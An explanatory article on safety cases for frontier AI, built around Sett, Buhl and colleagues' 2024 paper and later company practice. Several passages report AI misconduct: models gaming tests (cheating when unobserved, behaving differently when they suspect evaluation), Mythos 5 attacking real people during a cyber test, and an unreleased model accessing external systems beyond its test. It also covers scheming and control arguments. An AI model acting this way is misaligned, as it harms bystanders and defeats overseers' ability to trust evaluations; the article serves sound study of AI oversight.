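# Gaurav Sett on safety cases as a tool for governing frontier AI

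## Gaurav Sett's work and what a safety case is

Gaurav Sett is an AI policy researcher at RAND, an American policy research organisation. In a 2024 paper, he and four colleagues propose that developers of frontier AI write safety cases, whether for their own leadership or for a government. Frontier AI means general-purpose AI systems that match or exceed the most capable systems available at the time. A safety case is an organised argument, backed by evidence, for treating a system as safe enough in a particular context of use. Nuclear operators, railways and petrochemical firms already write them.

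Gaurav Sett wrote *Safety cases for frontier AI* with Marie Buhl, the corresponding author, and Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung. The Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, published it in October 2024. The five write as "we" throughout, and an outsider cannot tell who drafted what.

### Sett's background and other writing

Sett trained as a computer scientist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, where he took a bachelor's and a master's degree. He interned at the Georgia Tech Research Institute, the Federal Reserve Board and the Washington Post, and then held a fellowship at RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center. RAND's page *Gaurav Sett* now lists him as an assistant policy researcher and a doctoral student at the RAND School of Public Policy. He is also a non-resident fellow at the Institute for Progress (IFP), a science and technology policy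 think tank. RAND's page and IFP's page *Gaurav Sett* both give his research focus as frontier AI and national security.

RAND lists one publication under Sett's name. In October 2024, the month the safety-case paper appeared, he published a commentary on how AI could automate AI research and development. Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025) draw on it in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* when they say that AI companies have a motive to automate their own work and that someone should track how much of the companies' code AI agents write.

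According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), research staff at the leading companies now hand core tasks to teams of AI systems, and some no longer write code themselves, although OpenAI's GPT-6 still fails some debugging problems that experienced researchers can solve in hours or days. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to build the means to "pace" the automation of AI R&D through international coordination. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Institute for Progress, assesses that request. Sett did not co-write the report.

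### What a safety case is

Buhl and her co-authors start from the premise that a company building frontier AI should be able to explain why it thinks a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. They wrote when AI systems could already help with cyberattacks and showed early signs of deceptive behaviour, and they thought later systems might help people make biological weapons or become hard to control. A company could have good reasons to believe its system will do none of this without having written them down in a form that others could check.

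They take their definition from a 2007 British Ministry of Defence safety standard. "Safe enough" is weaker than "safe". The authors use it interchangeably with "does not pose unacceptable risk", so somebody has to decide how much risk is acceptable. The context of use is mainly who can access the system and how. It tends to be far wider for a frontier AI system than for industrial equipment, because companies release these systems to large numbers of people who can use them for almost anything, and a safety case for such a release has to cover all of that. The authors divide a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope.

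A safety case is meant to inform a "go/no go" decision, such as whether to build, deploy, buy or license a system. The developer writes the case, a reviewer checks it, and whoever has the authority, such as a board of directors or a regulator, uses it to decide. Sometimes one body, such as a regulator, both checks the case and makes the decision. In some settings the developer begins writing the case before the system exists and keeps revising it for as long as the system is in use.

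The paper is not quite consistent about who reviews the safety case. Its executive summary describes review by an independent third party as typical, while the main text allows for a reviewer inside the company. The difference matters because the developer writes the safety case, holds most of the information and usually wants approval. The review is the only point before the decision when someone with no stake in the outcome might examine the reasoning, and some of that protection is lost if the reviewer works for the developer.

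According to the authors, a safety case differs from other safety paperwork because the developer has to argue for an outcome. A developer might truthfully state that a system's design meets the relevant standards, or that it tested the system with the best techniques available. Both statements could be true of a dangerous system, since the standards may have gaps and the best available techniques may be poor. In a safety case, the developer has to claim that the system is safe enough and show how the standards and tests bear on that claim.

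The same goes for test results. Suppose a company reports that its model did badly on a set of questions about handling dangerous pathogens. To conclude from this that the model will not help anyone start an epidemic, the company has to assume that the questions cover the knowledge an attacker would lack, that its testers tried hard enough to draw out what the model can do, and that customers will not be able to add the missing ability afterwards. Any of these assumptions could be false. If the company publishes only the score, readers have to fill in the assumptions themselves, and they will fill in different ones. A safety case requires the company to write them out so that a reviewer can challenge each one.

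The authors also place the burden of proof on the developer. Everyone involved presumes that the system is unsafe until the developer has argued convincingly that it is not. If reviewers instead had to find a reason to stop a release, an unstudied hazard would give them no grounds to do so, and the release would go ahead. Under the presumption of danger, the developer must either study the hazard or explain why it can be left alone.

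This is a demanding rule for a technology whose makers do not understand its inner workings. Buhl and colleagues accept that if a developer cannot produce an adequate safety case for a sufficiently advanced system, it should not deploy that system. They consider a possible exception, in which people have good grounds for thinking a system safe but cannot easily write those grounds down or communicate them. They grant that this could happen in theory but find it hard to imagine in practice. That seems right for an organisation with the resources of a frontier AI company. A decision-maker who allowed the exception would also be relying on the developer's confidence, which a safety case is supposed to replace.

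### Where safety cases came from

Companies in energy, petrochemicals and transport used to demonstrate that something was safe by showing that they had followed specific design rules. Accidents from the 1960s to the 1980s cast doubt on this approach. The complaint, which the authors take from a 2017 handbook chapter by the safety engineer Tim Kelly, was that design rules gave companies no incentive to assess their systems' safety comprehensively.

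A rule deals with a hazard that its writers already knew about, and usually with one part of an installation at a time. An engineer can satisfy every rule, yet no one may ever check whether the plant as a whole is safe, with its particular parts working together on its particular site. This is more likely with an unusual design, because the people who wrote the rules had a different one in mind. A safety case makes the company that builds or runs the plant responsible for answering that question. The company can still use compliance with a rule as evidence, but it has to explain what the compliance is evidence for.

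The practice spread from those industries to defence, aerospace, software and self-driving cars, and is now recognised best practice in Britain. Buhl and colleagues report that practitioners mostly consider safety cases effective, but that there is little empirical evidence either way and the nature of the risk makes such evidence hard to produce. Critics, including the MIT engineer Nancy Leveson, argue that a safety case can give false assurance.

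Older industries turned to safety cases after finding their rulebooks inadequate, but AI developers in 2024 had no comparable rulebook. The authors think one would be hard to write because AI systems change quickly and have few standard designs. The historical argument therefore applies only partly to AI. It gives a reason to doubt that design rules would be enough, but the older industries had long experience of how their plants fail, and a developer writing the first safety case for a new kind of AI system has much less to draw on.

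### Safety cases and safety frameworks

A safety framework is a developer's company-wide policy for assessing and reducing severe risks from all its frontier systems. Sixteen companies had promised to publish one before an international AI summit in early 2025, and by the time the paper came out, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the start-up Magic had done so. In its framework, a company names the dangerous abilities it worries about and sets capability thresholds, the levels of ability above which it says more safeguards are needed. It also explains how it will measure those abilities and outlines possible safeguards.

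A company has one safety framework, but it would write a separate safety case for each system. The two documents also do different jobs. The authors note that a safety case can certify that the company has followed its framework, which is useful but not enough. A company might set a capability threshold far too high, test a new model honestly, find that it falls below the threshold and release it. The company would have followed its framework without showing that models below the threshold are harmless.

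For this reason the authors require the developer to justify the framework as well as comply with it. A safety case built on capability thresholds has to explain why the developer put the thresholds where it did, and why a system that stays under them is safe enough to deploy as intended. The authors concede that a good framework should already contain this reasoning. The safety case prompts the developer to supply it when a decision about a particular system is pending.

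They also think safety cases can improve the frameworks. A company that writes its framework years ahead has to choose between precise promises, which may turn out to be the wrong ones for systems nobody yet understands, and loose promises such as "our safeguards will be sufficient to prevent unacceptable risk". A loose promise on its own is almost meaningless, because the company can declare it kept whenever it likes. If the company must also produce a safety case arguing that its safeguards are sufficient for a particular system, the promise means more and the framework can stay flexible. How much more it means depends on the quality of the review, since a company that reviews its own work leniently can satisfy a loose promise with a weak argument.

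### What the paper covers

Buhl and colleagues limit their proposal to frontier AI because, they argue, these systems are among the most likely to cause severe harm and raise assurance problems that other systems do not. They expect safety cases could also suit some narrower tools, such as AI systems for biological design. The duty would fall on organisations that design and train complete frontier systems, not on the many firms that build products on top of them. In 2024, those organisations were a handful of private companies.

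Within frontier AI, they look at catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of extremely large harm, such as tens of thousands of deaths, hundreds of billions of dollars of economic or environmental damage, or serious disruption to the social and political order. They say they chose this focus because the companies' own safety frameworks concentrate on such risks. An excellent safety case of the kind they describe need not mention the many harms below that scale, such as a system misleading its users or treating some of them unfairly every day. They say that safety cases could address other risks but do not work out how.

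They write about the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union, partly because those jurisdictions are prominent in the debate and partly, they acknowledge, because they know them best. They do not cover China.

Their main example is deployment, which means releasing a system to certain users or applying it to certain real-world tasks, though they note that a developer could also write a safety case before starting a training run. They seem to have had releases to outsiders chiefly in mind. (A footnote says "internal deployment", but the same sentence then adds internal deployment as a further use, so the first "internal" is almost certainly a slip for "external".) This focus has aged worse than the paper's other limits. Once a company's researchers are handing core tasks to teams of AI systems, a new model may do consequential work inside the company before any customer sees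 it, and a safety case completed only for the public release comes after that work has begun. The authors do advise developers to start drafting during development, but a draft that no reviewer has checked is not much of a safeguard for a system already in use.

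## How a safety case for an AI system is built

Buhl and colleagues illustrate the four components with a sketch of a safety case for an imaginary AI system. They do not claim that a safety case with this structure or content would be sufficient, even for near-term systems.

### Scope

The scope sets out the conditions under which the argument holds. It should describe in detail the system and how the developer plans to deploy it. It should also list the changes that would require an updated safety case and any other limits, such as an expiry date or an assumption that a safeguard will withstand attempts to bypass it. If the developer rules out a use, such as medical diagnosis, it may have to explain how it will prevent that use.

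The imaginary system is a neural network with a trillion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. The developer trained it on web text using 10^26 computing operations, then tuned it with human feedback to be helpful, harmless and honest. Anyone with a free online account can send it requests. An AI assistant monitors use of the system and flags suspected breaches of the usage policy to a staff member.

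Models tend to get more capable after release, because people find better prompts and write better software around them, and because developers train them further. Under the sketch, the developer therefore has to show that the system would still be safe after a year of expected improvement in prompts and surrounding software, and after some additional training. Once improvements have used up this margin, the developer has to produce a new safety case. (The sketch puts the additional training at "over 10%" of the computing power of the original run, which makes little sense as a limit. The intended wording is presumably "up to 10%".) The margin is a forecast, so a sudden jump in what people can get out of the model would leave the safety case out of date before anyone had planned to replace it.

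The broad scope of a safety case for general release was already a problem in 2024, because nobody can examine every way such a release might go wrong. Sett and co-authors think this may get harder as systems improve, and that developers may have to write safety cases for particular applications instead. But they also think better risk assessment and safeguards might let the scope stay broad.

Anthropic has since narrowed the scope by user. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes one model in two forms. Fable is open to everyone and has extra safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos has looser safeguards and is available only to vetted people and organisations. A safety case for Fable would therefore have to rely on the safeguards, and one for Mythos on the vetting.

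### Objectives

Objectives define "safe enough" in terms a reviewer can check. A typical objective is a risk threshold, a limit on how likely a given level of harm may be. Other industries often use two thresholds. Risk above the upper one is unacceptable, risk below the lower one needs no further work, and for risk in between, the operator must take every reasonable precaution. An objective can also be a comparison, as when a carmaker argues that its self-driving car is at least as safe as a human driver. Where the law requires a safety case, the regulator typically sets the objectives.

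In the sketch, the yearly probability that the system causes an event killing 1,000 or more people must stay below 1 in 10 million. Elsewhere, the authors give tens of thousands of deaths as an example of catastrophic risk, so the sketch also covers somewhat smaller disasters.

No developer could show that it meets this objective by running the system and counting disasters. Buhl and colleagues do not work this out, so the calculation here is this reference's own. Assume that disasters happen at random, at a constant rate of λ per year. The probability of seeing none in T years is then e^(−λT). The 95% upper bound on the rate is the value of λ at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

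e^(−λT) = 0.05, so λ = ln(20)/T ≈ 3/T

This bound falls to 1 in 10 million only when T reaches about 30 million system-years. A system-year here means one year of the whole deployment, however many people use it, because the objective concerns the whole deployment. After one year without a disaster, the bound is three disasters a year, which is no reassurance. Pooling systems would not help much. A hundred systems with ten disaster-free years each would lower the bound to 3 in 1,000, which is still 30,000 times too high, and pooling them assumes that all hundred are equally dangerous.

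The developer therefore has to argue indirectly. It might claim that the system lacks certain abilities and could not kill a thousand people without them. Any such claim could be wrong, and the chance of that can be far larger than the risk the objective allows. If a reviewer is 99% sure that the developer's tests have not missed a dangerous ability, the remaining 1% is still 100,000 times larger than the objective's 1 in 10 million. To accept that the system meets the objective, the reviewer would have to believe that even a system with the missed ability would cause such a disaster less than once in 100,000 years, and it is hard to see what evidence could support that.

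Sett and his co-authors do not expect early safety cases to contain figures this precise. They think developers may start with broad objectives stated in words, cover only a few kinds of risk, or use proxies such as capability thresholds. Over time, they want objectives to move towards direct measurements of risk, with separate targets for separate hazards, as in nuclear energy. For very rare disasters, though, developers can only produce better-supported estimates of the risk. If a developer states its objective as 1 in 10 million before it has such an estimate, the safety case will look more exact than it is.

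### Arguments

In the argument, the developer breaks the objective into smaller claims that together imply it, and explains which evidence supports each one. A reviewer has to check whether the smaller claims, if true, would establish the objective, and whether the evidence supports them. The developer should also state how confident it is in each claim and in the conclusion. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), which draws on safety engineering to rethink safety cases for frontier AI, lists such confidence assessments among the characteristic features of safety cases in older industries.

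Developers can choose their line of argument. They can estimate the risk directly, compare the system with other systems, or appeal to guidelines, an approach the authors adapt from European railway regulation. For direct estimates they take four families of argument from *Safety Cases* (2024), by Clymer and colleagues:

- Inability: the system could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting.
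- Control: the system could not cause a catastrophe given the control measures around it.
- Trustworthiness: the system could cause great harm, but it reliably behaves as its developer intends.
- Deference: AI advisers that people have good reason to believe say that the system is safe.

Clymer and colleagues arrange these arguments by how powerful the AI is. The developer of a weak system can argue that it is unable to cause serious harm. As systems grow more powerful, developers have to concede that the systems could do more, and argue on other grounds that they are safe.

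The sketch uses an inability argument. The developer claims that the system is not capable enough to cause serious harm even if it attempts to, splits this claim into capability limits, and offers evidence that the system stays within each one. Most of the effort goes into justifying the limits and showing that the tests measure what they should. The list of limits also has to be complete, because a system could stay within all of them and still be dangerous through an ability that nobody thought to include. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge further gaps, such as how to count abilities that help defenders as well as attackers, and how to deal with harm from malfunctions, which has little to do with how capable a system is.

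*Safety case template for frontier AI*, published in November 2024 by researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI and the UK AI Safety Institute, was the first detailed follow-up. It sets out an inability argument for cyberattacks. The developer begins with risk models, which describe how the system might contribute to serious harm, and uses them to derive proxy tasks that stand in for real attacks. It then defines the settings for the tasks, runs the evaluations, and argues from the results that the system's cyber abilities do not pose unacceptable risk.

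This last step works only if the proxy tasks are no harder than the attacks they stand for, since otherwise a system could fail a task and still manage the attack. Similarly, a developer learns little from a system's failure if it gave the system worse tools or less time than an attacker would. The template is presented as a proof of concept whose specifics remain uncertain. Even so, a reviewer can see which proxy task is supposed to rule out which attack, and can dispute that link.

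### Evidence

Evidence can be almost anything observable that supports a claim. Buhl and colleagues mention tests, mathematical models, formal proofs, expert judgement, and records of the company's plans and procedures. In the sketch, the developer supplies a report on how it identified the risks, the results of an expert consultation that set the capability limits (with the experts' names), an evaluation report that includes the test script, a report from outside testers who tried to make the system misbehave, and a forecast of how much the system will improve after release.

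In 2024, the authors thought developers could already gather reasonable evidence that a model lacks dangerous abilities. Many evaluations of such abilities existed, and developers could set thresholds by asking experts, analysing how an attack might unfold, or measuring how much a model helps people with a task. Experts disagreed about how valid the evaluations were, but the authors still found it plausible that the techniques were adequate for the systems available at the time.

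They were much less hopeful about evidence for the other families of argument. Their main worry was that systems might change their behaviour strategically to pass tests, so that behaving well in tests would show little about how they behave in use. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published in December 2026 by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI, formerly the AI Safety Institute), makes this worry more pressing. It draws on AISI's tests of models before release. In 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. Marie Buhl is also a co-author of the technical report behind the findings, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026).

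For a safety case, whether a model considers that it is being tested matters less than whether this changes its behaviour, and there is little evidence on the second question. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting way to cheat, and it cheated in 34% of runs. When peralice added a line to the prompt saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line lowered the rate for the earlier Fable 5.1 only from 57% to 53%. The experiment was a couple of days' work on one task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

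To see whether Mythos 5.2's awareness of being tested affected its behaviour, Anthropic examined transcripts from the model's behavioural audits with interpretability tools, which try to read a model's internal states. In 43% of the transcripts, the readings connected that awareness to a concrete choice the model made, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how far the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Without that estimate, a reviewer cannot tell how much to discount a good test result.

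The problem could also affect inability arguments, because a model that recognises a test might hide what it can do. None of these figures shows a model doing so. Buhl and colleagues expected safety cases to rely increasingly on an understanding of systems' inner workings, which developers did not have in 2024. Anthropic's audit is a step in that direction, but it falls far short of certifying that a model will behave the same way when it believes nobody is testing it.

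### How inability arguments have held up

Buhl and colleagues predicted that early safety cases would rely mainly on inability arguments, and that these arguments would stop working when systems eventually crossed the dangerous thresholds. In cybersecurity this took about two years.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a test of three OpenAI models on Zero Energy, a simulated company network. The network had strong security controls and, unlike the institute's earlier networks, no weak path planted for models to find. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra on all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run took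 15.4 hours and cost $168.

AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the test, so the results do not show what a member of the public could do with them. But this is the right way to test an inability argument, which is about what a system could do without safeguards. Two flaws are more serious. A setup error gave the models extra access at the start, and nobody was defending the network. A real company with alert defenders might have fared better. Even so, it would be very hard to write an honest safety case on the 2024 template for either Astra model.

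OpenAI had in effect already given up on an inability argument. Its safety framework has a "Critical" threshold for cyber ability, which a model reaches if, for example, it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets given only a broad goal. In August 2026 OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that its coming Astra model reaches this level. If the developer carries the burden of proof, that admission defeats the argument. OpenAI later gave GPT-6.2 Astra the Critical rating, and AISI says its results support the rating for both models.

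In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an evaluation that included finding unknown flaws in real software and hardware, neither GPT-6 Astra nor GPT-5.6 Sol solved any challenge graded "Elite", though Astra succeeded on 39% of those graded "Hard", compared with 17% for Sol. A developer could try to rebuild the inability argument around a higher threshold, but it would then have to argue that a model able to break into a hardened company network is harmless as long as it stays below that threshold, and few reviewers should accept that.

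In other areas, developers still argue, at least in part, that their models are incapable of causing the harm. Anthropic judges that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon. It also judges, with some uncertainty, that the model cannot replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Anthropic therefore has to rely on safeguards and restricted access for known weapons, but it can still cite the model's limits for new ones.

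An inability argument about automating AI research can weaken in a different way, when there are too few hard tests to find a model's limits. In June 2026 METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates frontier models, ran Anthropic's Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper bound on the model's abilities without more hard tasks. METR still thought the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, but it based this partly on past trends and on information from Anthropic. In observations from September, published in November, METR (2026) was uncertain but thought it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research. Both conclusions may well be right, but the tests alone no longer establish them, so a safety case that relies on them depends more on judgement and on what the developer chooses to share.

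### What could replace them

For cyberattacks, OpenAI now cites its safeguards. In September 2026 it reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests of whether the model could be talked into giving forbidden cyber assistance, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but about one request in twelve still succeeded. To build a safety case from this figure, OpenAI would have to explain how often real attackers would succeed, what they could do with the answers, and what its other safeguards would catch.

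*Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) develops safety cases for systems that might manipulate people. It predicts that inability and control arguments will both fail for sufficiently advanced systems, because both require the system's abilities to stay below some level. The developer would then need a trustworthiness argument, showing that harmful manipulation is inconsistent with the system's learned goals, its training, or other basic features of its alignment, meaning how far it behaves as intended.

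Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) contains an argument of this kind for a model already in use. Its section on misalignment in high-stakes settings makes eight claims, which combine different families of argument. Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly (a limited inability argument), that severe hidden misalignment across all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely (a trustworthiness argument), and that safeguards would probably prevent catastrophe from several of the remaining kinds of misalignment.

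The trustworthiness claim rests on four others, about Anthropic's experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, the training of the models in question, and an assessment of their alignment. Anthropic says each makes hidden misalignment "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", and concludes from all four that it is "very unlikely". This is reasonable if the four are unlikely to all be wrong for the same reason. Test awareness might be such a reason, because models that behave well whenever they suspect a test could make both the alignment assessment and the record of earlier models misleading. Anthropic acknowledges, as one of the report's limitations, that test awareness may be more common than it believes.

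An incident in July 2026 also counts against the argument that models are trustworthy. During an AISI cyber test, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) re-created the situation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* and found that the model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. They found similar results in other companies' models. A developer therefore cannot dismiss bad behaviour in a test by saying that the model thought nothing was real, because the model may make the same mistake in a real situation.

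In its September system card, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, which had been "very low", to "low". It explained that recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations had made it less certain. Developers should update a safety case this way when they get bad news. But the rating is in words, so a reviewer can't tell how far either "low" or "very low" is from 1 in 10 million.

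In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the argument for METR using only Anthropic's internal version of the report. A reviewer who has only the document can examine the reasoning but has to take the results on trust. Buhl and colleagues want reviewers to check some of the evidence themselves, for instance by repeating selected evaluations.

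Deference remains the least developed of the four families, though Anthropic's report includes Claude's review of the risk assessment. A safety case based on such a review would need separate grounds for trusting Claude's judgement about models that come from the same company and may share Claude's faults.

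## How companies would use safety cases

Companies can use safety cases for self-regulation, through internal policies, voluntary commitments and industry-wide guidelines, without any law requiring it. Buhl and colleagues see three uses. Senior managers can consult a safety case when deciding whether to start a training run or deploy a system. The development team can use it throughout the system's life to assess how safe the system is and which safeguards it still needs. The company can also show it to governments, users and firms that build on its models, to give them reason to trust the system. Many aerospace and self-driving car companies use safety cases in all three ways.

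The authors compare safety cases with sharing test results and other information piece by piece. Suppose a company learns after release that users can bypass one of its safeguards. If it has only separate test reports, its staff must work out from scratch which conclusions depended on that safeguard. With a safety case they can look this up, because it links each safeguard to the claims that depend on it. But a safety case written to reassure customers may serve managers badly, since its writers have a reason to play down the doubts that managers most need to know about.

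### From the writers to the decision-makers

Buhl and colleagues sketch a process for a company deciding whether to release a new model. A designated team writes the safety case, a separate internal team reviews it, and the company's leaders receive the approved version and make the decision. In *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, Buhl, Hilton and colleagues describe a similar process for the UK institute AISI, in which the reviewer is a red team, a group whose job is to attack the argument. Both the red team and the decision-maker can reject the safety case and send it back with comments, so a weak one may go through several rounds of review.

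To keep these jobs apart, Sett and his co-authors suggest the Three Lines Model, a popular scheme for dividing risk management duties within an organisation. In its usual form, the first line is the teams that build and run a product, who manage its risks day to day. The second line is a risk or compliance function that advises and challenges those teams. The third line is internal auditors, who check everyone else's work and report to the board, so that the managers they audit cannot easily silence them.

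The paper mentions the three lines of defense model in one sentence and does not specify what each line should do. The natural reading is that the development teams write the safety case, the risk function reviews it, and the auditors check that the review was real. The auditors might ask whether the reviewers saw the raw test results, how long they had, and whether they have ever rejected a safety case.

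### Supporting a safety framework

A company can use a safety case to record that it followed its safety framework. A safety case can also let the company commit to outcomes in that framework instead of exact safeguards, and it can require the company to justify its capability thresholds.

Early frameworks offered little justification. In *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks*, Kasirzadeh (2024) found no rigorous reason in the first version of Anthropic's framework for the number of deaths or amount of damage it counted as catastrophic. A developer could argue for a higher threshold to place its system in a lower risk class. Kasirzadeh also points out that several models could be dangerous together even if each is below the threshold. A safety case for a single system would leave out this risk unless it also covered the other models.

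Anthropic's framework has since moved towards committing to outcomes. Earlier versions listed the controls required at each level of danger. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, which took effect in July, calls such lists "overly rigid" for future models and describes the argument a developer should make instead. If a model could significantly help people with basic technical training to make known chemical or biological weapons, for example, the developer should make "a strong argument" that using or stealing the model will not make individuals and small teams significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm. Anthropic does not call this a safety case, but the idea is much the same.

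Pistillo (2025), in *Towards Frontier Safety Policies ‘Plus’*, proposes that a company's safety framework and its safety cases should influence each other. Companies would commit to writing safety cases at set milestones in development and deployment. They would then adjust their safeguards and the framework based on each safety case's conclusions and the level of confidence in them.

AISI connects safety cases to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies made at a summit in Seoul in 2024. The companies promised to assess the risks of their models, define when those risks would be unacceptable, and identify ways to reduce them. Hilton and colleagues' 2025 paper for AISI, also called *Safety Cases*, argues that safety cases can help companies keep these promises, because a framework is only a plan, and to carry it out a company must show that a given system is safe. AISI's researchers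 acknowledge that nobody can yet write a full and correct safety case for frontier AI. They do not know how to word the main claim, how to put a number on confidence in an argument, or how far test results carry over to new situations.

### Revising a safety case

Buhl and colleagues describe a safety case as a living document. The developer sketches the argument while planning the training run, and uses the sketch to find safeguards it must build in early, such as filtering dangerous material out of the training data. After release, the developer tracks whether the claims still hold. If the safety case relies on the model refusing a certain share of harmful requests, the developer should measure the share it refuses in real use. The developer can update the safety case at regular intervals or in response to triggers, such as a new jailbreak (a way of talking a model out of its restrictions)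 or a large improvement in what people can do with the model. AISI gives the example of a jailbreak posted on social media. The company's incident team could check whether the safety case already allows for it, and strengthen the safeguards if not.

Anthropic had to make a revision of this kind in 2026. According to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, its classifiers for blocking help with biological weapons were off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months. In August the company downgraded its February verdict. A safety case that cites a classifier needs to claim both that the classifier works and that it is switched on wherever the argument assumes it is. The second claim is easy to take for granted, and testing the classifier would not have caught this mistake.

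Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the change. But the gap lasted most of a year, so periodic review is a poor substitute for continuously checking the facts an argument depends on.

### Costs

The authors concede that a safety case presupposes a fairly high standard of risk management, which costs money, and that someone has to keep the records and turn them into an argument. But they argue that only companies below that standard would have to spend more to meet it, and that companies which keep their existing promises to manage risk should have little to add. Templates and shared industry guidance could reduce the work of keeping records and writing the argument.

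The reply about risk management is valid but incomplete. A company has little reason to object to work it has already promised to do, but the paperwork is still considerable. Anthropic's August Risk Report is 186 pages long, according to SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026), and the company has committed to publishing one every three to six months. The paper also omits delay, which may be the largest burden. If reviewers can reject a safety case, a finished model may sit unused while competitors release theirs.

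### When a company judges its own case

The obvious weakness of self-regulation is that the same company writes and judges the safety case. Buhl and colleagues want different parts of the company to write, review and stress-test it. They acknowledge that an ethics board is more independent than an internal safety team, but its members may have less time and less experience with frontier models.

A company can also undo the formal separation of its internal reviewers. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from its models. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Whichever account is right, internal reviewers work for people who can reorganise their team.

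Outsiders are harder for a company to reorganise than its own staff. The authors suggest that outsiders could supply evidence, answer particular questions for the reviewer, or review the whole safety case for the board. There is some sign that outside review helps. Google DeepMind has published a safety case arguing that its models are incapable of scheming, which means secretly working towards goals of their own. Outside reviewers who examined it in April 2026 raised new concerns that affected its scope and how far it could be used to make decisions.

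Another remedy, which the authors take from Clymer and colleagues, is a "risk case", in which a third party argues that the system is dangerous. They propose it for regulators, but a board could commission one too. It addresses confirmation bias more directly than ordinary review, because a reviewer who starts from the company's argument tends to look where the company looked, while someone building the opposite argument has to look for hazards. However, the third party needs access to the model and the test data, and in self-regulation the company decides whether to grant it.

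The authors call third-party involvement a goal to strive for, but the commitment they ask of developers requires only internal review.

### Recommendations to developers

Buhl and colleagues ask developers to:

- write safety cases for their next generation of systems, starting with the arguments already implicit in their published documents;
- commit to not deploying future generations until a safety case has passed internal review, and consider doing so for the next generation already;
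- hire and organise people to write and review safety cases;
- start each one early in development and keep updating it after deployment;
- share them with governments, and consider sharing versions, redacted if necessary, with other firms, researchers and the public;
- work with the rest of the industry on methods.

They also warn decision-makers not to rely on safety cases until the methods are more robust. This is in slight tension with the commitment on deployment. The two are compatible if leaders can use an early safety case to block a release but need further grounds to approve one.

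### What companies have committed to

Google DeepMind has come closest to the recommendation on deployment. In February 2025 it announced a process (Google DeepMind, 2025) in which it develops safeguards and a safety case for a model with critical capabilities, and releases the model generally only if a corporate governance body reviews and approves the safety case. Staff keep updating the safety case afterwards. The condition applies to general release, so it would not stop the company from using a model internally. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) reached version 3.1 in April. An assessment of that version, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes its stricter security standard but criticises its thin new section on governance and continued reliance on internal judgement.

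According to The Decoder, under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI writes Capabilities Reports on what a model can do and Safeguards Reports on how well the protections work, and considers both when deciding whether to deploy it. These reports could provide much of the evidence for a safety case, but they wouldn't necessarily include an argument that the safeguards are enough for the model's capabilities.

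OpenAI has gone further on training. In August 2026 it paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, after an unreleased model had accessed external systems during a cyber test. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the company was also preparing a new version of its framework. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* stated that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, though full safety cases are for now an "aspirational north star". If OpenAI follows through, reviewers would examine a system before it is finished, whereas Sett and his co-authors mostly discuss release decisions.

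Anthropic publishes Risk Reports. Its experts draft each one, and colleagues and usually some outsiders criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then approve it. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that elects most of the board, normally hear of the decision afterwards. This separates duties less strictly than the Three Lines Model does, because the officer in charge of carrying out the Responsible Scaling Policy also helps to judge the result.

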